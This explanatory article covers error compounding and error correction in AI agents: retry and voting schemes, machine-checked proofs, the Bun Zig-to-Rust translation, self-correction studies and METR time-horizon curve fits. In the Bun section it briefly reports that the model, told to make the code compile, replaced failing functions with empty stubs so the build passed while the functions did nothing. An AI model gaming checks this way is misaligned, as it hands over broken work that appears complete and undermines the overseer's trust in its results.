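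$$s_n = (1-e)\,s_{n-1} + r\,(1-s_{n-1}).$$

The chance stops changing when as many runs leave the track as return to it, which means that $e s = r(1-s)$, or $s = r/(e+r)$. For a run that starts on track, the full solution is

$$s_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1 percent and a recovery rate of 20 percent per step, the chance of being on track levels off at about 95 percent. After 20 steps, it is within a tenth of a percentage point of that level. Without repair, the chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be 0.004 percent. Dziri and colleagues derived a limit of the same form for lucky recoveries, but deliberate repair can make the recovery rate far higher than luck would.

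The 95 percent is the chance that the run is on track when it ends, but almost every run of 1,000 steps will have gone off track at some point. Ending on track is good enough for a program that somebody can fix before release, but it doesn't undo a wrong payment that an agent has already sent.

Even a few permanent errors bring the exponential decline back. If one error in 100 cannot be repaired, the chance of success is about 87 percent after 1,000 steps, 37 percent after 10,000 and 0.007 percent after 100,000.

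Miranda's May 2026 post does not report whether this curve fits real success rates better than $(1-e)^n$ does. A test would need long tasks, because the two formulas give 97 and 95 percent after five steps, which would be hard to tell apart, but 95 and 37 percent after 100 steps. A curve that levels off would not prove that repair was the cause, because a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks can also produce that shape.

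### Retrying with a checker

One way to repair errors is to check each step before going on and retry it if it is wrong. Suppose that a model gets each attempt right 99 percent of the time, that attempts are independent, and that a perfect checker rejects every wrong one. If the model gets three attempts at each step, all three fail once in a million steps ($0.01^3$), so a task of a million steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time. The last column of the table assumes a checker that accepts 0.1 percent of wrong attempts.

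| Tries allowed per step | Success over a million steps, perfect checker | Success with 0.1% of wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.002% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 0.004% |

With a perfect checker, high reliability takes few extra attempts. The first attempt usually succeeds, so each step takes about 1.01 attempts on average. Each additional attempt allowed per step makes it possible to do a task 100 times as long with the same reliability.

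With the imperfect checker, about one step in 100,000 is both wrong and accepted (0.01 × 0.001). A million steps contain about ten of these errors, and retries cannot remove them because only rejected steps are retried. The checker still extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 69,000. For an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, it could miss at most about one wrong step in 14,000.

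Checkers can also reject correct steps. This only wastes effort if the model starts the step afresh, but a model that edits a correct step may break it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for when checking is worthwhile. Let $c$ be the share of wrong steps that the checker flags and $g$ the share of those that the model then fixes. Let $f$ be the share of correct steps that the checker flags by mistake and $b$ the share of those that the model then breaks. Checking helps only if

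$$e\,c\,g > (1-e)\,f\,b.$$

Suppose the error rate is 1 percent, the checker flags 90 percent of errors, and the model fixes 80 percent of the flagged errors. If the checker also flags 5 percent of correct steps and the model makes a fifth of those wrong, accuracy per step falls from 99 to 98.7 percent. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error falls from 37 to 28 percent. A small false-alarm rate matters this much because there are 99 correct steps for every wrong one. The paper predicts that checking should help most on long chains of dependent steps, though its data do not test this cleanly.

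### A million steps without an error

Many tasks have no checker, but a system can still ask for several answers and compare them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but that their success rate dropped to zero as more were added.

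Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system puts into the next prompt. Each call starts with a fresh context, so the error rate can't rise because of a long history or a record of past mistakes. The measured error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

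For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues analyse the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with each other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

They used a lead of three votes. The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000, so under the formula a wrong answer would win about once in a billion moves, and the whole task would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. If the error rate were 1 percent, the task would succeed about 34 percent of the time with a lead of three and about 99 percent with a lead of four. Three and four tries with a perfect checker give almost the same results, since the chance of failure per step is close to $e^k$ in both cases. But voting takes at least $k$ answers per step, while retrying takes little more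 than one on average.

Requiring a lead is also much more effective than taking a simple majority. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses majority votes among a fixed number of independent answers. With three answers and an error rate of 1 percent, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000 if wrong answers agree. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers this to about one in a million, and rarely takes more than three answers because the first three usually agree.

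MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were possible signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time.

The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. A lead of three votes requires at least 3.1 million valid answers. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by combining price with error rate, and estimate that this saved thousands of dollars compared with other commercial models. According to their formula, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of that number.

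Splitting the task into single moves is essential to keep the cost down. If each call had to produce many moves, two answers would seldom match exactly. At an error rate of 1 percent per move, asking for 100 moves per call would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and asking for 1,000 by about 23,000.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The strategy is known in advance and fits into the prompt, and a short description of the disks contains everything the next call needs. Each position has one right move, so the system can tally votes by counting identical answers. The researchers could also measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the right answers.

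Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can find one. In most real projects, deciding on the steps is part of the work, and two good answers may look different. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that error correction can overcome a small, steady error rate, but weak evidence that a million-step research project could be divided in the same way.

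### When mistakes are correlated

Retries and votes work in these calculations because a second attempt is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake. An average error rate does not show whether this is true. A model could have a 1 percent chance of failing at every step, or it could always fail at one particular step in 100 and never at the others. Three tries would almost eliminate the errors in the first case but would not help in the second.

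Meyerson and colleagues checked whether separate runs make the same mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs had no wrong move in common. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than the one or two times expected if errors were independent, particularly when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. They suggest that rewording the prompt between attempts could make mistakes less alike.

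Suppose a model is always right except at one step in 10,000, where it gives the same wrong answer 90 percent of the time. Its average error rate is only 0.009 percent, but a million-step task contains about 100 of these difficult steps. At each one, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer about once in 730 times. Requiring a larger lead makes this worse, because the most common answer is wrong.

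A perfect checker works much better. Four tries at each difficult step would still fail on about two thirds of them, but 88 tries at each would give a 99 percent chance of getting through them all. Retries can therefore overcome correlated mistakes, but only if the model has some chance of producing the right answer and the checker accepts it.

The checker's mistakes may also be correlated with the model's. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 10 percent of wrong steps and a step needs approval from all three. Only 0.1 percent of wrong steps get through if the reviewers' misses are independent, but 10 percent get through if they all miss the same steps. This is a particular risk when the reviewers are copies of the model that did the work.

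### Machine-checked proofs

Formal mathematics comes closest to the perfect checker. Lean, a proof assistant, is a program that checks every inference in a proof written in a formal language. A model can write a faulty step, read the error message and try again as often as its budget allows. If Lean accepts the complete proof, the mistakes made along the way do not affect its validity.

*Magenta* (2026), a study of proof attempts on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME competition, shows how many mistakes a successful process can contain. One of the systems, Leanstral, runs Lean repeatedly while it works and then submits its result to a separate outer check. About 55 percent of the distinct results from its internal checks contained an error or a tool failure. Syntax errors made up 8 percent of the internal errors but less than 1 percent of the failures at the outer check, where most failures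 came from parts of the proof the system had not completed.

A checker can reject every bad proof without helping the model find a good one. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests models on writing programs and proving them correct in the languages Lean, Dafny and Verus. In Lean, models often cited theorems that do not exist, and they also failed to complete proofs when they had found suitable theorems. In Verus, many syntax and type errors remained even after 15 rounds of repair, while in Dafny models soon got past such errors. The recovery rate therefore depends both on whether the checker catches the error and on whether the model can use the feedback.

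The software around Lean can also make mistakes. Lean lets a writer put "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and issues a warning rather than an error. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), which compares repairing a failed proof with starting again, initially counted 224 attempts containing "sorry" as successes. This inflated the results for retrying more than those for repair. After correcting the labels, the researchers resubmitted all 7,217 remaining successes to Lean, which confirmed every one. People must also check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

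Much research mathematics does not yet exist in a form that Lean can check. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that searches for informal proofs of an open problem about communication over unreliable channels. Three models must all approve a complete proof. The system also extracts lemmas (smaller results used in a larger proof) from its attempts for use in later ones. No proof assistant checks these lemmas, so a false one that gets through could cause errors in many later attempts.

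### Tests for programs

Programmers rely on weaker checks. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but a program can follow them and still do the wrong thing. A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one, so it can miss any fault that this input does not trigger. The mistakes that survive therefore tend to be concentrated in behaviour that nobody thought to test.

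One large example is Bun, a software project that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. He chose Rust because its compiler catches many of the memory errors that had affected Bun.

Sumner first discussed the work with the model for about three hours, and this produced a guide to translating common patterns. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

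None of the code worked at first. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the system divided among the copies and worked through. The next check was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in a language that did not depend on the translation. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. The new version passed on all six platforms with no tests deleted or skipped, and Sumner merged it 11 days after starting.

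The work produced 690 million output tokens. If one token in 10 million had contained a harmful error that nobody repaired, there would have been about 69 such errors. The compiler errors show that the model made far more mistakes than that, but most of them did not last.

Sumner supervised the process for most of the 11 days. He read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When the copies interfered with each other's files, he restricted the commands they could use. When he told the model to make the code compile, it replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty ones. The code then compiled, but those functions did nothing, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. Before merging the code, he also confirmed that the tests were actually running.

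The tests did not catch everything. By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and he says the team had fixed them all. Most involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig version performed a necessary operation inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Rust omits the equivalent statement from the version that users receive, so the operation ran only in the version that developers use for debugging. In another case, a temporary value that nobody had replaced reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272.

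Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result he reports. No comparison project supports his estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year. The count of 19 faults also predates the first stable release of the Rust version, 1.4.0, which came out on 20 August, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Bun's release notes for the next version, 1.4.1, list more than a dozen faults as new in 1.4.0. The notes do not link these faults to the translation, and 1.4.0 also added many new features.

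Outside evidence supports part of the account. In July, Willison inspected a copy of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and found the Rust version of Bun inside it, so the translated code was already running on many computers. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the newsletter writer Gergely says he thinks others could repeat the process if they had an engineer who knew the code very well, extremely thorough tests and a willingness to spend heavily. Few projects start with a complete working version and a million checks of how it should behave. Bun is therefore good evidence of what strong checking makes possible, but not of how reliable a model would be at writing a new program with few tests.

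### Self-correction without an outside check

When no compiler, test or proof assistant is available, a model can still reread its answer and revise it. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Experiments that did provide feedback did not show that a model could recognise its own mistakes.

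The recovery formula helps explain why revision can help in one experiment and do harm in another. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same equation to repeated rounds of revision. Here, $e$ is the chance that a model changes a right answer to a wrong one, and $r$ is the chance that it corrects a wrong answer. After many rounds, accuracy approaches $r/(e+r)$ regardless of where it started.

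Suppose that in each round of revision a model changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 20 percent of its wrong answers. Its accuracy will approach 80 percent wherever it starts, so revision helps a model that starts at 60 percent and hurts one that starts at 90 percent. A developer therefore needs to know both rates before asking for a revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight sets of questions and tasks. They estimated $e$ and $r$ from one round and predicted accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions were close to the results. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula implies. With a perfect checker that kept the model from changing right answers, accuracy rose toward 100 percent.

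These experiments support the two-state equation, but they do not provide the result Miranda was looking for. In each round, the model revised a complete answer and saw only the latest version. In a long output, a mistake can affect everything written after it, and self-conditioning may lower the chance of recovery as mistakes accumulate.

Developers can train models to correct themselves better. *SC-Captioner* (2025) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning over several rounds of revision improved self-correction in mathematics, and applies the idea to describing images. Successful training must raise $r$, lower $e$ or both. If training led the model in the example to spoil only 1 percent of right answers and correct 30 percent of wrong ones, its limit would rise from 80 to 97 percent.

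More recent evidence is mixed but less negative than the 2023 results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports substantial gains from self-correction both with and without outside help, especially on complex tasks. The gains were steadier when models could consult outside sources. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) still describes methods based on a model's own criticism as brittle and suited mainly to large models that already reason well. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* argues that the effect of self-correction depends on the type of task.

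An average recovery rate can also hide mistakes that a model will never correct. Suppose a model starts with equal numbers of arithmetic slips and false beliefs about obscure birthdays, and in each round it corrects 40 percent of the remaining slips but none of the false beliefs. The first round removes 20 percent of the errors, but half the original errors will remain however often the model rereads its work, because it has to look up the birthdays it doesn't know. If the model never spoiled a right answer, the formula would use the 20 percent rate to wrongly predict steady progress toward perfect accuracy.

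## Failure rates of AI agents on longer tasks

In real work, it is often hard to tell when an agent made a mistake and whether it fixed it, so it is easier to count how often agents complete whole tasks of different lengths. METR has the best-known data of this kind. Researchers have used these data to study whether an agent's hazard rate (its chance of failing in the next part of a task, given no failure so far) stays constant, falls or rises as the task goes on. Several answers fit the data. They give similar estimates for the length of tasks an agent can complete half the time, but very different estimates for the length of tasks it can complete 99% of the time.

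### How METR measures time horizons

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. About four engineers make timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's "human time". For the 29 percent of tasks without a valid measurement, METR used an expert's figure instead. An agent then attempts each task several times on its own, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the agent took.

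METR fits a logistic curve to these results. If $t$ is the human time in minutes and $p$ is the agent's chance of success, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each agent. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{a/b}$ minutes. At the 80% horizon the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the horizon is $2^{(a-\ln 4)/b}$.

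Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in METR's first study, in March 2025. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton ran METR's code and got $a$ = 4.13 and $b$ = 0.70 for this model. With these values, the formulas give time horizons of about 60 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 15 minutes at 80 percent, close to METR's published 59 and 15 minutes.

By February 2026, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures to put a firm upper limit on its horizon. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

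The estimates also depend on how researchers process the data. Ruiqi Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, refitted METR's results in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). For Opus 4.6, Zhao's fit gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours, close to METR's estimate, and implies an 80% horizon of about 68 minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it gives a 50% horizon of 17 hours, compared with METR's estimate of about 6 hours.

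METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

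The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks than the earlier suites. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A horizon of a working week therefore does not mean a model can do everything a person does in a week.

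### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This would explain why an agent that can do an 8-hour task might fail at a 16-hour one, even if the longer task seems to be just two 8-hour tasks in a row.

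This is the product rule again, with a minute of human time as the step. If the hazard rate is $\lambda$ per minute, the agent completes a task of $t$ minutes with probability

$$S(t) = \exp(-\lambda t).$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $\exp(-\lambda t)$, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is its half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay.

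Under the horizon formula given earlier, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.322, for every agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon would therefore be 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error. The formula also predicts that the model's 90% horizon would be about 9 minutes and its 99% horizon 51 seconds.

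Ord found that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable constant instead of two. Under the exponential curve, halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon, which explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. Ord thought that long tasks might consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But he called the evidence suggestive and did not test the fit formally.

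Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would imply about 6 percent at 12 hours. Their actual success rate was above 20 percent. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, but Ord noted that the data also combined people of different ability, which can produce the same slower decline.

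### Fits with a falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-(t/s)^k\right).$$

The constant $s$ sets the scale and $k$ sets the shape. If $k$ is 1, this is Ord's exponential curve. If $k$ is above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, as it does for a machine that wears out. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. If $k$ is 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the completed length doubles.

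Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table compares shapes of 1, 0.6 and 0.37 at the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 0.6 | $k$ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

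Agents with a lower shape parameter do better on long tasks and worse on short ones. Newer models had much lower hazard rates than older ones but nearly the same shape parameters, so progress had mostly extended the success curve to longer tasks without changing its form.

These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because the Weibull curve's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The curve's better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve.

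OpenAI's internal figures follow a similar pattern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. At a constant hazard rate, doubling the task length would have lowered success from 46 to about 21 percent. In March, the rates were 23 and 13 percent, whereas a constant hazard rate would have predicted about 5 percent for the longer tasks.

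### Easy and hard tasks in the same curve

Another possible explanation is that a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the hazard rate seem to fall, which can happen even if the rate is constant in every task. In the same OpenAI figures, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for running finished models, so the tasks clearly differ in more than length.

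Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and the agent has a half-life of 16 hours on the easy tasks and 1 hour on the hard ones. The last column shows what a single constant hazard rate would predict, which is the square of the average success rate in the row above.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Prediction from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
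| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | – |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 50% | practically 0 | 25% | 13% |

The average success rate falls more and more slowly relative to the prediction because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes. At 8 hours, almost all the successes are on easy tasks. One curve fitted to the averages would have a hazard rate that starts at about 0.37 per hour and falls toward 0.04, although the agent never becomes more reliable during any task.

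Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao worked out that any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, and any of METR's logistic curves with $b/\ln 2$ of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. If all tasks share one shape, a Weibull shape of 0.6 for the whole suite implies only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6, so it could be 0.6, 1 or 2. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard rate and still got a fitted shape of 0.53.

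Better measurements of the curve would not distinguish these combinations of shape and difficulty, because they all produce exactly the same curve. Hamilton's fits therefore cannot show that agents become more reliable as they work, and Ord concluded more in his revision than the data support. The fits can still help predict success on a new task drawn from the same mixture, because that prediction does not depend on why the curve bends.

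### Running the same task more than once

Tasks that take humans equally long seem to differ a great deal in difficulty for the same agent, which the average success rate doesn't show. METR has agents attempt each task several times, and Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of the sets of runs, all the attempts succeeded or all failed. If human time alone determined the chance of success and runs were independent, that share would have been only about 60 percent.

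Zhao uses this agreement to estimate the shape within tasks. In the example above, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 92 percent of the time if the task is easy and 25 percent if it is hard, or 58 percent on average. A single run of a two-hour task has the same success rate, because with a constant hazard rate, doing a task twice carries the same risk as doing one task twice as long, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks.

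For other shapes, let $Z$ be the difficulty of a task, so that the agent succeeds with probability $\exp(-Z t^k)$. Two independent runs both succeed with probability

$$\exp(-2Z t^k) = \exp\left(-Z\,(2^{1/k}\,t)^k\right),$$

which is the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. If the hazard rate falls within tasks and $k$ is 0.5, two runs are as risky as one run of a task four times as long. If the hazard rate rises and $k$ is 2, they are as risky as one run of a task only 1.4 times as long. Zhao therefore compares the curve for two successes with the curve for one and measures how many doublings of task length separate them. That number is $1/k$.

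Zhao applied this method to two releases of METR's data, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The 95% interval for $1/k$ did not lie entirely above one in any of the main analyses, so there was no clear sign of a falling hazard rate for any model. The intervals for the five strongest models in the older release all lay below one, which points to a rising hazard rate. For example, GPT-5 had a $1/k$ of 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At that value, GPT-5 was about as likely to fail at least once in two runs of a task as in one run of a task 1.2 times as long.

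Another researcher, Merlet Echavarría, compared one success with four in a row and got similar results. According to Zhao, the 50% horizon for four successes was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter.

These conclusions depend on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm, most importantly that runs of the same task are independent. If a technical fault spoils all the runs that METR starts together, their outcomes match for a reason unrelated to the task's difficulty, and the method wrongly counts this as a rising hazard rate. To reduce this problem, Zhao also did a comparison limited to runs from different batches, which produced the results above for the five strongest models. That comparison does not correct for faults that affect every batch.

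The method also assumes that METR did not choose which tasks to rerun based on the results, and that the range of difficulty is the same at every length. Errors in the human times can also affect the results, although random errors of the usual kind would hide a rising hazard rate rather than create one. In the newer release, how the tasks were timed made a large difference. The intervals for nine of the ten strongest models lay below one when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

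Zhao, the preprint's only author, writes that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, which Zhao then checked. Readers can easily verify the argument about mixtures themselves, but the evidence for a rising hazard rate is much weaker.

Zhao leaves two explanations open even if $k$ is above 1. The agent may become more likely to fail as it works, as it would if its errors compounded. Or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as difficult for the agent from the start. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from METR's data because each task in the suite has only one length. They would have to stop the same task at several points, with repeated runs at each. The experiments with running sums and letter strings varied length in this way and found rising error rates, but on artificial tasks.

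Knowing which explanation is right would help a developer decide whether to split long tasks. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time, and the developer can divide the task into two equal parts, each with a fresh start. If the hazard rate is constant within the task, splitting does not change the chance of success. If the hazard rate falls with a shape parameter of 0.6, splitting lowers the chance to 40 percent, because the agent goes through the risky early stage twice. If it rises as steeply as the GPT-5 estimate suggests, splitting raises the chance to 87 percent.

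### Tasks that are harder as well as longer

Hilton offers an alternative based on the hardest subtask. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain an especially hard one. As a rough approximation, he assumes that the agent's success depends only on the hardest subtask, so failures do not accumulate over time.

In his mathematical model, the task draws $n_T$ random numbers, which represent the difficulties of its subtasks, and the agent draws $n_M$ random numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if it has the largest number. Each of the $n_M + n_T$ numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so

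$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T}.$$

This is a Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of contests such as chess, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths. If $n_T$ is proportional to human time, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An agent at its 50% horizon would have a 33% chance on a task twice as long, compared with 25% under Ord's model. An 80% chance requires odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that gives just under 15 minutes, which is closer to METR's figure than Ord's estimate of 19 minutes is.

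Hilton's formula has the same shape as METR's logistic curve, but it also predicts a slope of 1 for every agent when natural logarithms are used. In METR's original data, Hilton found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 models and 0.56 for people. He expected values slightly below 1, because errors in the human times flatten the curve.

The newer data fit less well. Zhao's slope estimates for the ten strongest models in the larger suite range from 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.01 for Gemini 3 Pro. Noise in the human completion times could explain a low slope, but these models attempted nearly the same tasks, so it would explain the differences between them only if it were worst at the task lengths where the newest models begin to fail. Nobody has shown this, though it is possible because few people complete the longest tasks.

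Hilton's model, which he does not claim is complete, leaves out failures on subtasks other than the hardest, just as Ord's original model leaves out recovery from small errors. In a reply, Ord suggested a model in which an agent must pass every subtask in a series of varying difficulty. He regarded the constant hazard rate as a first approximation and expected a better model to replace it. Hilton agreed that longer tasks probably have both more subtasks and harder ones, but thought the data were too noisy to estimate the two effects separately.

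### How far the horizons can be trusted

All these analyses use the time a task takes a human as a measure of its difficulty for an AI. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount whenever human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by estimating each task's difficulty from the agents' results and plotting it against human time. They found that it roughly holds for most of the range, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

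An agent could therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with a fairly small improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take a much larger one. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian fitted curves that allow for the flat stretch and tested them on held-out groups of tasks. On average, these curves predicted success better than a logistic curve on all 12 measures. The estimates changed most for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

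Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated a general ability score for each agent without converting it to human time, and the rescaled scores almost matched METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its units of minutes and hours are misleading.

They are more cautious about tasks longer than about 30 hours, the most that the suite covered in October 2026. Beyond that point, difficulty might not keep rising steadily with human time. It could flatten again or rise steeply. The working-week horizon from November calls for care because it is longer than the range they examined. The relationship also varies by subject. In METR's own study of video understanding, human time was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed.

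Horizons measured on self-contained tasks with automatic scoring can also be much longer than those for ordinary work. OpenAI's 46% success rate on its own two-to-four-hour research tasks suggests a 50% horizon of at most about three hours, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 post on Ramez Naam's website, argues that the gap is widening. According to the post, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. However, the success rate on OpenAI's tasks is an estimate, and those tasks differ in kind from METR's.

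### Forecasts of 99 percent reliability

The choice of curve matters little for tasks near the 50% horizon, but far more for someone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100. The table lists the other horizons implied by four curves, given Zhao's 50% horizon of 664 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column shows how long the 99% horizon would take to reach 664 minutes if all horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the shape of the curve stays the same.

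| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait for 664 minutes at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 214 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 22 months |
| Hilton's model, slope 1 | 166 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 24 months |
| Logistic, Zhao's slope of 0.61 | 68 minutes | 20 seconds | 39 months |
| Weibull, matched to the logistic at 50% and 80% | 68 minutes | 8 seconds | 44 months |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about three and the 99% horizons by a factor of more than 70. The two curves at the bottom match at both 50% and 80%, but one has a 99% horizon two and a half times as long as the other. The gap was wider in the fits Ord discussed in 2026, where the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve was a twentieth of the logistic estimate. He leaned slightly toward the Weibull curve but concluded that nobody knows which is right.

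The growth of the 50% horizon is the same under all four curves, because it comes from comparing models over time and not from the shape of any one model's curve. Mahendrakar, in the title of a preprint that Zhao cites, also states that the 50% trend "barely depends" on which account is right, whereas every high-reliability forecast depends on it.
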